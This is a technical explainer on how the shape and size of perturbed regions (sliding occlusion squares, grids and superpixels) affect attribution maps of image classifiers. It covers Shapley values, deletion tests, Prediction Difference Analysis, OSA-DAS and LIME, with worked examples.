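# Occlusion patches, grids and superpixels: how the shape of a perturbed region affects explanations of image classifiers

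## How changing an image shows what a classifier uses

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as breeds of dog or kinds of tissue. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular photograph was classified as "beagle". Perturbation methods look for the reason by experiment: the investigator changes, or perturbs, part of the photograph, runs the classifier again and records how much the output changes. These methods need only inputs and outputs, so they work on any classifier, even one whose owner keeps its workings secret.

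Anyone who changes an image to see what a classifier uses must first decide which pixels to change together. Each such group of pixels is called a region, and regions range from squares to irregular areas that follow the outlines of objects. Their shape and size affect what the experiment can detect and how many times the classifier has to run.

### Outputs and attribution maps

For each class, the network computes a raw score, or logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If there are only two classes, with a score of 4 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is 0.88. If covering part of the picture raises the cat score to 4 without changing the dog score, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.5, although the evidence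 for a dog is as strong as before. An explanation therefore has to state which output it explains. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, explains the raw score of one class. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) uses the logarithm of the probability for some purposes and the probability itself for others.

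An attribution map gives each pixel or region a score for its influence on the output for one class, usually drawn as a heat map over the photograph. A high score on a dog's ear means that the output for "dog" depends on the ear, as measured by removing the ear in a specified way. It doesn't show what makes an animal a dog. If the high scores are on the lawn, the map may be correct and the classifier at fault. The way the ear is removed also matters. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

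### The five steps

Perturbation methods follow the same sequence, which Pihlgren and Främling (2024) break into five steps in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. A common size for the input image is 224 by 224 pixels.

1. Divide the image into regions. A grid of 7 by 7 gives 49 cells of 1,024 pixels each. A segmentation algorithm could instead produce about 49 superpixels, which are connected regions of similar colour or texture.
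2. Choose which regions to alter in each trial. The simplest plans alter one region at a time, or all regions except one. Another plan tosses a coin for every region and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.
3. Replace the pixels of the chosen regions with something else.
4. Run the model on every altered image and record the output. One such evaluation is a model run, the unit in which these methods count their cost.
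5. Turn the recorded outputs into a score for each region, and if desired for each pixel.

Step 3 is necessary because most networks need a full grid of numbers as input, so a region can't just be left out. (Some vision transformers, which read an image as a list of tiles, can skip tiles.) The usual replacement is a flat colour, often the average colour of the training images. Alternatives are blurring, pieces of other photographs and content filled in by a generative model. An unnatural replacement can itself change the output, which makes explanations based on that output harder to interpret.

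Published methods usually specify all five steps together. Pihlgren and Främling reasonably complain that this makes it hard to tell which step caused the improvement when one method outperforms another.

### Why not one pixel at a time?

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so altering them one at a time takes 50,176 model runs. The bigger problem is that neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Blücher and colleagues point out that if one black pixel in a dog's nose turns grey, the pixels around it still show a nose. For the same reason, Zintgraf and colleagues expected a network to cope fairly well with one unknown pixel, so in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) they removed square patches of connected pixels and gave each pixel the average result of all the patches that had covered it.

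In their earlier preprint, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), removing a single pixel, with all three of its colour values, did affect the prediction, which surprised the authors. The smallest patches also traced the outlines of objects very clearly. The authors still recommended larger patches for seeing which parts of an image count for or against a class, and mostly used 10 by 10 patches. Removing single pixels can therefore change a prediction, but it gives a poor picture of where the evidence lies.

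Larger regions make the map coarser. Unless regions overlap or have soft edges, every pixel in a region receives the same score, so the map cannot show which part of the region affected the classifier's output.

### Three ways to score a region

Write N for the set of all regions and n for their number. Let v(S) be the output when the regions in the set S keep their original pixels and all the others carry the replacement. Then v(N) is the output for the intact image, and v(∅) is the output when nothing of the image remains. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fit 26 published explanation methods into one framework. Three of the scoring rules in it, for a region i, are these:

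- Remove it alone: a(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)
- Keep it alone: a(i) = v({i}) − v(∅)
- Shapley value: φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|), where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, |S| is the number of regions in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Suppose we start from the fully replaced image and put the regions back one by one. The Shapley value φ(i) is how much the output rises when region i is put back, averaged over all possible orders. The values of all the regions add up to v(N) − v(∅), a property called efficiency.

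The first two rules are the extreme cases in this average. Keeping only one region measures how much it contributes when it is added first, and removing only that region measures how much it contributes when it is added last. With 49 regions, each case has a weight of 1/49, and the rest of the Shapley value comes from images in which some of the other regions are present and some are not. Including these images takes far more computation. Either simple rule needs 49 altered images and one reference run, but the exact Shapley value needs every subset of the 49 regions, about 563 trillion, so practical methods work from a sample.

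The rules can disagree completely. Suppose a classifier recognises cars by their headlamps, and a photograph shows two lamps, A and B. The output for "car" is 0.9 if at least one lamp is visible and 0.1 if neither is.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove alone | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Keep alone | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Shapley value | (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4 | (0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.4 | 0.8 |

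Someone who removes one lamp at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated features that are important as a group. Keeping one lamp at a time shows that both matter, but their scores total 1.6, twice the actual change of 0.8. The Shapley value divides the 0.8 equally between them.

Shapley values cannot distinguish two cues that can stand in for each other from two cues that are useless apart. Suppose the classifier instead outputs 0.9 only when both lamps are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Removing either lamp now gives a score of 0.8, and keeping either lamp alone gives a score of 0, but the Shapley values are still 0.4 each. The removal and keep-alone scores take less computation, and together they do distinguish the two cases.

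The example also depends on how the image is divided into regions. If a single region covers both lamps, removing it lowers either classifier's output by 0.8, and all three rules agree.

### Testing a map by deletion

Since different methods produce different maps of the same photograph, and nobody has the true map to compare them with, researchers need some other check. The deletion test takes a finished map, ranks the pixels by their scores and replaces them step by step in that order, with a model run at each step. If the map is good and the most influential pixels go first (MIF), the output should collapse early. If the least influential go first (LIF), it should hold up until near the end. The result for each order is the area under the curve of outputs, which amounts to the average output over the steps; Pihlgren and Främling use ten steps, from an intact image to a fully replaced one.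 A low MIF area is good, and so is a high LIF area. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which Blücher and colleagues defined, is the difference:

SRG = LIF area − MIF area

On a plot of the output against the share of the image replaced, both curves start together at the top left and meet again at the bottom right. In between, a good map's MIF curve falls quickly, while its LIF curve stays high and drops late. SRG is the area between the two curves.

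The first headlamp classifier can illustrate this test if we add two regions of empty road, C and D, that don't affect the output, and replace the regions one at a time. A map of Shapley values ranks A and B highest. Replacing the most influential regions first gives outputs of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.42. Replacing the least influential first gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.74, so SRG is 0.32. The map made by removing each region alone scores all four at zero, so their order depends on how the software breaks ties. Over many random orders, both averages are about 0.63 and SRG is about zero. The map made by keeping each region alone does exactly as well as the Shapley map because the test uses only the ranking. The test therefore can't detect that this map's scores of 0.8 for A and 0.8 for B overstate the effect.

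Combining the two orders helps because the random baseline of 0.63 depends on the replacement. If the replacement destroys the output almost at once, the baseline is low, and even a perfect map can beat it by only a little in the MIF order. A mild replacement causes the same problem in the LIF order. Subtracting one area from the other, as SRG does, cancels the baseline, and in the experiments of Blücher and colleagues SRG ranked methods far more consistently than either order did. Samek and colleagues had already proposed the area between the two curves in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), but later work rarely used it.

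Many papers also report an insertion test, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced alongside their deletion metric in *RISE* (2018). The test starts from an image with no original content, adds pixels back from most to least influential, and measures how quickly the probability rises. A larger area under the probability curve is better. If both tests use the same replacement, the insertion curve is the LIF curve read backwards, since an image with its top 30% restored is the same as one with its bottom 70% removed. Any difference comes from the choice of starting image. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), one reason to prefer deletion is that its early steps stay close to the real photograph, while insertion from a black image starts far from it. The paper also reports that finer grids, which give sharper maps, did better on deletion, while coarser grids, which give more spread-out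 maps, did better on insertion.

### Faithfulness and human outlines

The deletion test is meant to measure faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the model uses. Another common check compares the map with an outline or box a person has drawn around the object. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes one such measure, relevance mass accuracy, which is the sum of the scores inside the outline divided by the sum of all the scores.

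Faithfulness to the classifier and overlap with the object are different properties, and a map can have one without the other. If a classifier recognises ships by the water around them, a faithful map might put 90% of its score on the water. Its relevance mass accuracy would then be only 0.1, although its deletion curve would fall steeply. A map that fills in the ship would score 1, even though deleting the ship barely changes the output. Petsiuk and colleagues had this kind of case in mind when they called human-drawn boxes unfit for judging whether an explanation gives the true cause of a decision.

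Rao, Böhle and Schiele demonstrated this difference experimentally in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They arranged four photographs in a square and rewired the network so that each photograph had its own output, which the other three could not influence. Two opposite corners showed the same class. Grad-CAM, a method that builds its map from the network's internal activity, marked both corners, although only one of them could affect the output being explained. The mark on the other corner is certainly unfaithful, even though it looks right to a person because the object is there. Covering parts of the image with a grey square largely avoided the error, because covering a photograph disconnected from the output does not change that output.

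When a whole square containing two dogs of different breeds went through an ordinary network, the output for the first breed responded to features of the second dog. A check by position counts any score on the second dog as a mistake, even though the output depended on it. Rao and colleagues concluded that many apparent failures of this kind may show features the model really uses, but they could not say how many without a known right answer.

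SRG does not measure whether people find a map useful. Pihlgren and Främling note in *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, that users in a previous study preferred explanations from a method called CIU to those from the better-known LIME and SHAP. One could not have predicted this preference from the SRG figures.

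## The sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether a classifier locates the object in a photograph or just uses its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded how the network's output changed at each position. Other authors call this the occlusion test or occlusion sensitivity. Researchers still use it, and its weaknesses explain much of the later interest in regions of other shapes.

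### The experiment of 2013

The classifier was an eight-layer convolutional network that took colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and the responses of one filter at all positions form a feature map. Training the network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a public collection sorted into 1,000 classes, took about 12 days on one graphics card.

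For each position of the square, Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class and the label with the highest probability. They also recorded the total activity in the feature map of layer 5, the last convolutional layer, that responded most strongly to the intact photograph.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" shows results for three photographs. The first shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view. In the second, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on a car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. The third contains several objects. The strongest map responded to faces, while the probability depended on a dog. The network combines many feature maps, so the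 most active one does not necessarily determine the label.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model clearly locates objects in the scene. Three photographs can show that a network sometimes does this, but not how often. Zeiler and Fergus also used the test to check their technique for drawing the image structure that excites a given feature map. When the square covered that structure, the activity in the map fell sharply, which supported the drawings.

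In a separate experiment, they covered the same part of the face by hand in five photographs of dogs. They then measured how consistently the internal features changed in the same direction across the dogs, with lower scores for closer agreement. In layer 5, hiding the right eye, left eye or nose gave scores of 0.067, 0.069 and 0.079, against 0.107 for random parts of the dog. The gap nearly vanished in layer 7. Five dogs provide only slight evidence, but the experiment is an early example of choosing a region by its content, which the sliding square ignores.

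### The procedure and its cost

Take an image of n by n pixels, a square window of side w and a step, or stride, of s pixels.

1. Run the intact image x and record the output f(x).
2. Put the window in the top left corner, replace the pixels inside it and run the model again. The drop is d = f(x) − f(x with the window replaced).
3. Move the window s pixels to the right and repeat. At the end of a row, return to the left edge and move down s pixels.
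4. Paint the recorded drops onto a map.

The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) writes the drop as f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − m)), where m is 1 inside the window and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. This sets the covered pixels to zero, which is usually a dull grey because many programs subtract the average colour from an image before passing it to the network.

There are two common ways to do step 4. Centre painting writes each drop at the pixel in the middle of the window. *Grad-CAM* (2016) does this in its appendix, and pads the photograph with zeros so that the map is the same size as the photograph. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* uses averaging, which gives each pixel the mean drop of all the windows that covered it.

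Without a border, the number of positions is ((n − w)/s + 1)². For a 224-pixel image and a 16-pixel window:

| Stride | Positions per side | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (no overlap) | 14 | 196 |
| 8 | 27 | 729 |
| 1 | 209 | 43,681 |

Classifying the intact image adds one run. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of runs. At stride 1, the size of the window hardly changes that number, and a 32-pixel window still needs 37,249 runs. The setting with the fewest runs turns the test into a fixed grid, which divides the evidence for a feature that lies across a grid line between two cells.

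### How the window blurs the map

The effect of the window is easiest to see in an additive model, whose score is the sum of a contribution c(u) from each pixel u. Suppose that a grey pixel contributes nothing. Covering a window then lowers the score by the sum of c(u) over the pixels inside it. With centre painting at stride 1, the map's value at each pixel is this sum for the window centred there, so the map shows the true contributions blurred by the window.

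Averaging blurs it a second time. In one dimension, a contribution k pixels away now counts with weight 1 − |k|/w, as long as |k| is less than w. Suppose that a row of pixels contains a single cue worth 0.4, at pixel 10, and that the window is 3 pixels wide:

| Pixel | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre painting | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
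| Averaging | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Pixel 9, for example, lies in three windows. Two cover the cue and one does not, so its average is 0.8/3, or 0.27. Both maps add up to 1.2, three times the true total. In two dimensions the sum is w² times the true total, or 256 times for a 16-pixel window, so the scores in an occlusion map can be read as shares of the output only after dividing by that factor.

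A square window makes a single influential pixel appear as a square in the map of scores. Centre painting gives a flat square of side w, and averaging gives a square of side 2w − 1 that fades from the middle outwards. With averaging, a 16-pixel window spreads the pixel over a width of 31 pixels, about a seventh of the width of the image. A round window would produce a disc, so a block-shaped patch of high scores doesn't show that the evidence in the photograph has that shape.

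Blurring can also move evidence. If there is a cue of +0.4 at pixel 10 and a cue of −0.4 at pixel 11, covering both with a 3-pixel window produces a drop of zero. Centre painting then shows +0.4 at pixel 9 and −0.4 at pixel 12, where there are no cues, and zero at both cues. Averaging gives +0.13 at pixels 8 to 10 and −0.13 at pixels 11 to 13, so each cue keeps its sign but loses two thirds of its strength. Averaging is therefore the safer choice when a photograph holds evidence both for and against a class.

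*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports the same smearing in a benchmark. It extends the test that arranges four photographs in a square, and applies occlusion to the network's internal layers as well as to the image. Localisation fell slightly at later layers. The activation maps are coarser there, so a larger share of the windows straddle two photographs. However, occlusion did better at later layers when all four photographs went through an ordinary network, so the overlap is only one influence on the result.

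### Two cues that can stand in for each other

Real networks are not additive, and redundant cues cause a worse error than blur. The first headlamp classifier outputs 0.9 if either lamp is visible and 0.1 if neither is. If each lamp shrinks to a single pixel, one at pixel 10 and the other at pixel 15, a 3-pixel window can never hide both, so the output never drops and the map is blank.

A 7-pixel window hides both cues only when its centre is at pixel 12 or 13. Centre painting gives those two pixels a score of 0.8 and all others zero, so the map peaks between the cues, where there is no evidence. Averaging produces a plateau of 0.23 from pixel 10 to pixel 15, with 0.11 at the pixel on either side. The plateau includes the cues but doesn't distinguish them from the four empty pixels between them. No window size produces two separate peaks, because a window either misses the effect or covers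 the whole span.

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single combination of regions, and call it unbiased when the features outside the window are independent of those inside. If they mean statistical independence, the condition is too weak. Even if the two cues were statistically independent, removing one would still give an estimate of 0 when its Shapley value is 0.4. The estimate is right in general only if the effect of covering the window doesn't depend on what is visible elsewhere.

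### Changing the size of the window

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, occluded an image with grey squares of different sizes and showed the resulting maps side by side. Only the larger squares gave maps that focused on the main subject. They attribute the difference to the network's nonlinearity, which makes the effect of removing a group of pixels depend heavily on how many are removed at once. The maps alone don't establish this explanation, because even in an additive model, a large square lets scattered positive and negative contributions cancel, leaving high scores only where the evidence is consistent.

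Ancona and colleagues' better evidence comes from a property they call Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, their scores add up to the drop in output when all n are removed together. Removing one feature at a time satisfies this for n = 1 by definition. For larger n, they drew 100 random sets of each size, up to about 80% of the input, and correlated the summed scores with the measured drops. In all their experiments, the correlation for one-at-a-time removal fell steadily as n grew, although on simple models it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets.

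They also proved that none of the methods they compared can satisfy the property for every n unless the model behaves linearly, in which case all the methods give the same scores. A shallow network that judged film reviews behaved almost linearly. The random sets contained scattered pixels, though, so the figures do not measure how quickly single-pixel scores fail for a compact square.

An area of an image can matter to a classifier even when no single pixel in it matters much. For example, the lack of ink in the middle of a handwritten zero is a good sign that the digit is a zero. Removing one pixel at a time gave the middle almost no score, but Integrated Gradients scored it highly. That method averages the network's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. When Ancona and colleagues deleted the top-ranked pixels, the one-at-a-time ranking did more damage at first, but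 after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking did more, probably because many pixels in the middle act together.

*Grad-CAM* tried square windows with sides from 10 to 90 pixels and called 35 a good trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* had recommended a square with sides of 10 pixels, about a twelfth of the area, for almost the same reason. The two studies replaced the covered pixels in different ways, and both chose a size by how the maps looked, so neither choice is evidence that the maps are faithful to the classifier.

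### Prediction Difference Analysis

A grey square is also a new object in the photograph, and the network may react to it. Prediction Difference Analysis, the method in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, tries to estimate what the classifier would output if the pixels in the window were unknown. In principle this is an average over everything that could have been there:

p(c | x without W) = Σ p(W = v | the rest of x) × p(c | x with W = v)

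Here c is the class, W is the window and v runs over all possible contents. The full sum is infeasible to compute, so Zintgraf and colleagues drew ten samples per window and averaged the resulting probabilities. More samples made no significant difference.

The samples came from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve over many pixels at once that captures how neighbouring pixels vary together. For a 10 by 10 window, the sampling took account of the surrounding pixels in a 14 by 14 patch, which leaves a margin of two pixels on each side if the window is in the middle. The score is the weight of evidence:

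WE = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without W), where odds = p/(1 − p)

A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a score of 3.17, while a smaller fall from 0.99 to 0.9 gives 3.46. The logarithm therefore makes small changes visible when the probability is close to 1. A negative score means that the class became more probable without the window. In a picture of a cockatoo, the face counted for "cockatoo" and parts of the body counted against it. One suggested explanation is that the body was evidence for the network's second choice, a white wolf.

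With sampled replacements, a window scores highly only if it matters to the class and its content is hard to predict from the pixels around it. Compared with pasting in the same area from other photographs, which ignores the surroundings, this method gave maps that concentrated more on the object and no longer marked parts of a saxophone that were easy to predict from neighbouring pixels. But if a network recognises an animal by a regular texture, the sampler may restore the texture, and the window then scores low even though the network uses it.

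Zintgraf and colleagues point out that the averaged maps from different window sizes were not just averages of one another. In an additive model with a fixed replacement, single-pixel scores would determine the map for every larger window, so their observation fits the view that these networks combine pixels in more complicated ways. In another experiment, they explained a classifier close to this additive case, a logistic regression that separated brain scans of 70 HIV patients from those of 70 healthy people with 69.3% accuracy. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of its inputs. The score of each 3 by 3 by 3 cube in those maps is close to the sum of the contributions inside the cube, and the derivation of the blur applies almost exactly.

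A 10×10-pixel window at stride 1 has 46,225 positions in a 224×224-pixel image, so drawing ten samples at each position requires 462,250 model runs. Explaining one image took an average of 20, 30 or 70 minutes, depending on the network. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) criticises this slowness and adds that a normal distribution models natural images poorly, especially when it accounts for only a local patch.

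Better samples would not solve the problem of redundant cues. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) constructs a small classifier with three inputs, two of which support the decision, yet all three receive a score of zero. The paper reports the same failure with a photograph of a zebra, where removing different visual features one after another did not produce useful scores.

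### Later repairs

Most fixes change what fills the window. Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey with random pixel values in 2014, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* mentions generative models that fill the window with plausible content.

In *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*, Wei, Chang and colleagues divided the photograph into 200 superpixels instead of sliding a square across it. They recoloured each superpixel ten times, each time with a single colour drawn from the photograph's own colour distribution. The 2,000 runs took about 3 minutes, compared with about 30 for the sliding method on the same type of network. They found their maps more consistent and closer to human intuition, but they judged this by how the maps looked,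 which doesn't establish whether the maps are faithful to the classifier. Using 400 superpixels gave the maps more detail but also more noise.

Valois, Niinuma and Fukui, in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (from the 2024 computer vision conference WACV), kept the square but changed how the occluded photograph is compared with the intact one. They were concerned that a network never trained on partly covered photographs may react to the unfamiliar look of the image rather than to the missing evidence. Training usually does include other alterations, such as rotations and colour shifts, so their method, OSA-DAS, makes 32 randomly altered versions of the intact photograph and 32 of each occluded one. It takes the network's internal description of each version, just before the final classification step, and finds the main directions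 in which each set of 32 descriptions lies. The more the directions for an occluded photograph differ from those for the intact one, the higher the hidden square's score.

The comparison with plain occlusion used 64-pixel squares for both methods, three networks and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet:

| Measure | Plain occlusion | OSA-DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.328 | 0.331 |
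| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.549 | 0.539 |
| Minimal size (lower is better) | 0.251 | 0.231 |
| Overall (higher is better) | 0.880 | 0.901 |

Plain occlusion did slightly better than OSA-DAS on both established tests, deletion and insertion. OSA-DAS won on minimal size, a new measure from Valois and colleagues, who also developed the method. Minimal size is the share of the photograph that one must restore, in the order of the map, before the classifier's internal description matches that of the original. The overall score is insertion minus deletion, divided by minimal size, so the new measure determines which method ranks higher. Valois and colleagues object that deletion and insertion favour methods tied to one class. That is a fair point, but minimal size relies on the same internal descriptions as OSA-DAS.

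OSA-DAS needs far fewer squares because it places them where the network's gradient is large. But each square has 32 versions, so even 256 squares, a number that worked well in the paper's trials, require 8,192 runs. The method also needs the gradient and the network's internal descriptions, which the owner of a secret model would not provide. These results give little reason to prefer it to the plain grey square for faithfulness.

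### The test in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly use occlusion as a quick check on a model built for some other purpose. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) used it to compare networks trained under different size limits. They slid a 5 by 5 window with stride 1 across 32 by 32 pixel images and averaged the drops from overlapping windows, which takes 784 runs per image. Networks with few layers relied on features spread across the image, and less restricted ones relied on parts such as a dog's face, though the trend was small at equal accuracy. Averaging with this window smears a point over 9 of the 32 pixels in each direction, so the maps could not have shown very fine evidence in any of the networks. The occlusion also mainly replaced darker-than-average pixels with the average colour, an unusual choice that makes the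 test less sensitive to bright features.

The window can have a different shape when the data are not images. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) examines classifiers that detect depression from recordings of brain activity, using a window that covers 50 consecutive measurements from one electrode and moves 25 at a time. The paper justifies this length as a compromise, because a long window makes it harder to locate the evidence and a short one may not disturb a pattern that extends over time.

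*Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations* (2025) applies the test to a network that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. On sample scans from ADNI, a large research collection, the scores were strong and concentrated. They were more diffuse on scans from a Latin American collection, where the network was less accurate. The authors suspect that differences in structure or brightness between the two sets of scans are the cause. An occlusion map can also be weak and diffuse because several areas carry the same evidence, and the maps cannot distinguish between these explanations.

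Occlusion can do badly on very large images. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) uses it as a baseline for explaining classifiers of whole microscope slides. On 45 slides, the paper measured how well each method's scores separate tumour patches from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Occlusion scored 0.625, while the paper's own method scored 0.949 and did better on every slide. A tumour can fill many patches with similar evidence, so covering one of them may hardly change the output. The new method also did better in the deletion test on 40 slides, but by a much smaller margin of 0.033.

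## LIME and the choice of superpixels

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) divides the image into superpixels, whose borders follow contours in the image, and removes about half of them at a time, whereas the sliding-square method removes one square at a time. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for classifiers of any kind, including text classifiers, where the regions are words. Text is already divided into words, but someone has to choose how to divide a photograph, and that choice can change LIME's explanation even if the classifier stays the same.

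### From photograph to highlighted superpixels

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the default settings of the standard software:

1. Segment the photograph. An algorithm called Quickshift divides it into d superpixels, about 60 on average for the ImageNet photographs in their experiments.
2. Switch superpixels off at random. For each of 1,000 altered images, toss a fair coin for every superpixel. Write z(i,j) = 1 if superpixel j keeps its pixels in image i, and 0 if the software fills it with its own average colour.
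3. Run the model on every altered image and record the output y(i).
4. Weight the images, so that those closer to the original count for more. If s of the d superpixels are off, the weight is π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), with ν = 0.25.
5. Fit a linear model, which predicts the output by adding a fixed amount β(j) for every visible superpixel to a constant β(0).
6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

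Step 5 chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(i) × [y(i) − β(0) − Σ β(j) z(i,j)]² + λ Σ β(j)²

The first term is the weighted squared error over all the altered images. The second term penalizes large coefficients, but with λ = 1 and 1,000 images it has little effect.

The original method differed in turning the removed superpixels grey and in selecting a small number K of superpixels before fitting their coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it with K = 10 on a photograph of a dog with a guitar. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21, and LIME produced a separate explanation for each. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which suggests why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. Each explanation took about ten minutes to compute.

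The "local" in LIME's name means that the linear model should describe how the classifier behaves close to the original photograph. But LIME decides by coin toss whether to remove each superpixel, so most of the altered images are far from the original. With 60 superpixels, about 97% of them lose between 22 and 38 superpixels and have weights from 0.72 down to 0.29. An image that loses only six would have a weight of 0.98, but such images practically never occur. The coefficients therefore describe how the classifier responds to photographs with about half of their content missing, and that damage can shift the output by itself.

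LIME's linear model can misrepresent the classifier that outputs 0.9 if at least one of two headlamps is visible and 0.1 otherwise. If each lamp has its own superpixel and the four possible images have equal weight, the average output is 0.9 with lamp A visible and 0.5 without it. Lamp A therefore scores 0.4, as does lamp B, and these scores match the Shapley values. But the fitted model predicts 1.1 for the intact photograph, which is impossible for a probability. The prediction is too high because a linear model adds both lamps' scores, even though the second lamp doesn't change the classifier's output once the first is visible.

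The same thing happens with real networks. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020), in *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation*, compared LIME's predictions with the outputs of Google's Inception network on six photographs. LIME's linear model predicted probabilities above 1 for four of them, including 1.63 for a chameleon to which the network assigned 0.99. Shi and colleagues attribute these errors to the independent coin tosses, which ignore the connection between neighbouring superpixels. They instead sample single superpixels, adjacent pairs and triples of mutual neighbours. With this sampling, the predictions fell within 0.02 of the network's output on all six photographs. However, the sample is small, and a model that predicts the intact image well does not necessarily rank the superpixels well.

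### What the coefficients measure

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of altered images grows. If ν is large, so that all images count equally, the value for superpixel j is

β(j) = 2 × (average output with j visible − average output overall)

Since j is visible in half of the images, this equals the average output with j visible minus the average output with j hidden. Like the Shapley value, this difference averages the effect of adding j over different combinations of the other regions. LIME counts every combination equally, while the Shapley value gives every size of combination the same total weight. LIME's scores therefore don't have to add up to the total change in the output.

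The difference matters when a feature extends over several superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed an artificial classifier that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If a single superpixel contains the shape, LIME correctly gives it a score of 1 and all others 0. If the shape touches p superpixels, each of them scores about 1/2^(p−1), because LIME keeps each superpixel with probability 1/2 and the shape is complete only when all p are kept. Runs of LIME on a handwritten digit, with the default 1,000 images, agreed with the formula. The last column below gives the Shapley value for comparison.

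| Superpixels touched | LIME score of each | Sum of LIME scores | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

A shape that touches six superpixels is complete in only one in 64 altered images, or about 16 of the 1,000. Dividing the photograph more finely can therefore make LIME almost unable to detect a feature that the classifier needs in full.

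For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value x(u) by a weight w(u) and adds up the results, the coefficient is simpler:

β(j) = Σ w(u) × (x(u) − r(u)), summed over the pixels u in superpixel j

Here r(u) is the replacement value. For any value of ν, a region's score is the total evidence that its pixels lose when their values are replaced.

Large networks are not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui tested how well this sum rule holds for them. They used Integrated Gradients instead of the fixed weights, with the replacement image as its blank input, and summed the results within each superpixel. They then compared the top five superpixels with LIME's using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels in both sets divided by the number in either. Random choices would give about 0.05. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the index was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3,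 so the two methods typically shared two or three of their top five. The index was 0.99 for a tiny network with one hidden layer, trained on smaller images. The sum rule is therefore only a rough guide to what LIME does on a large network.

Their proof also gives a number of altered images that is enough for stable coefficients, but this number is too large to be of much practical use. It grows with the seventh power of d and contains the factor exp(4/ν²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default setting. Far fewer images may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that 1,000 are.

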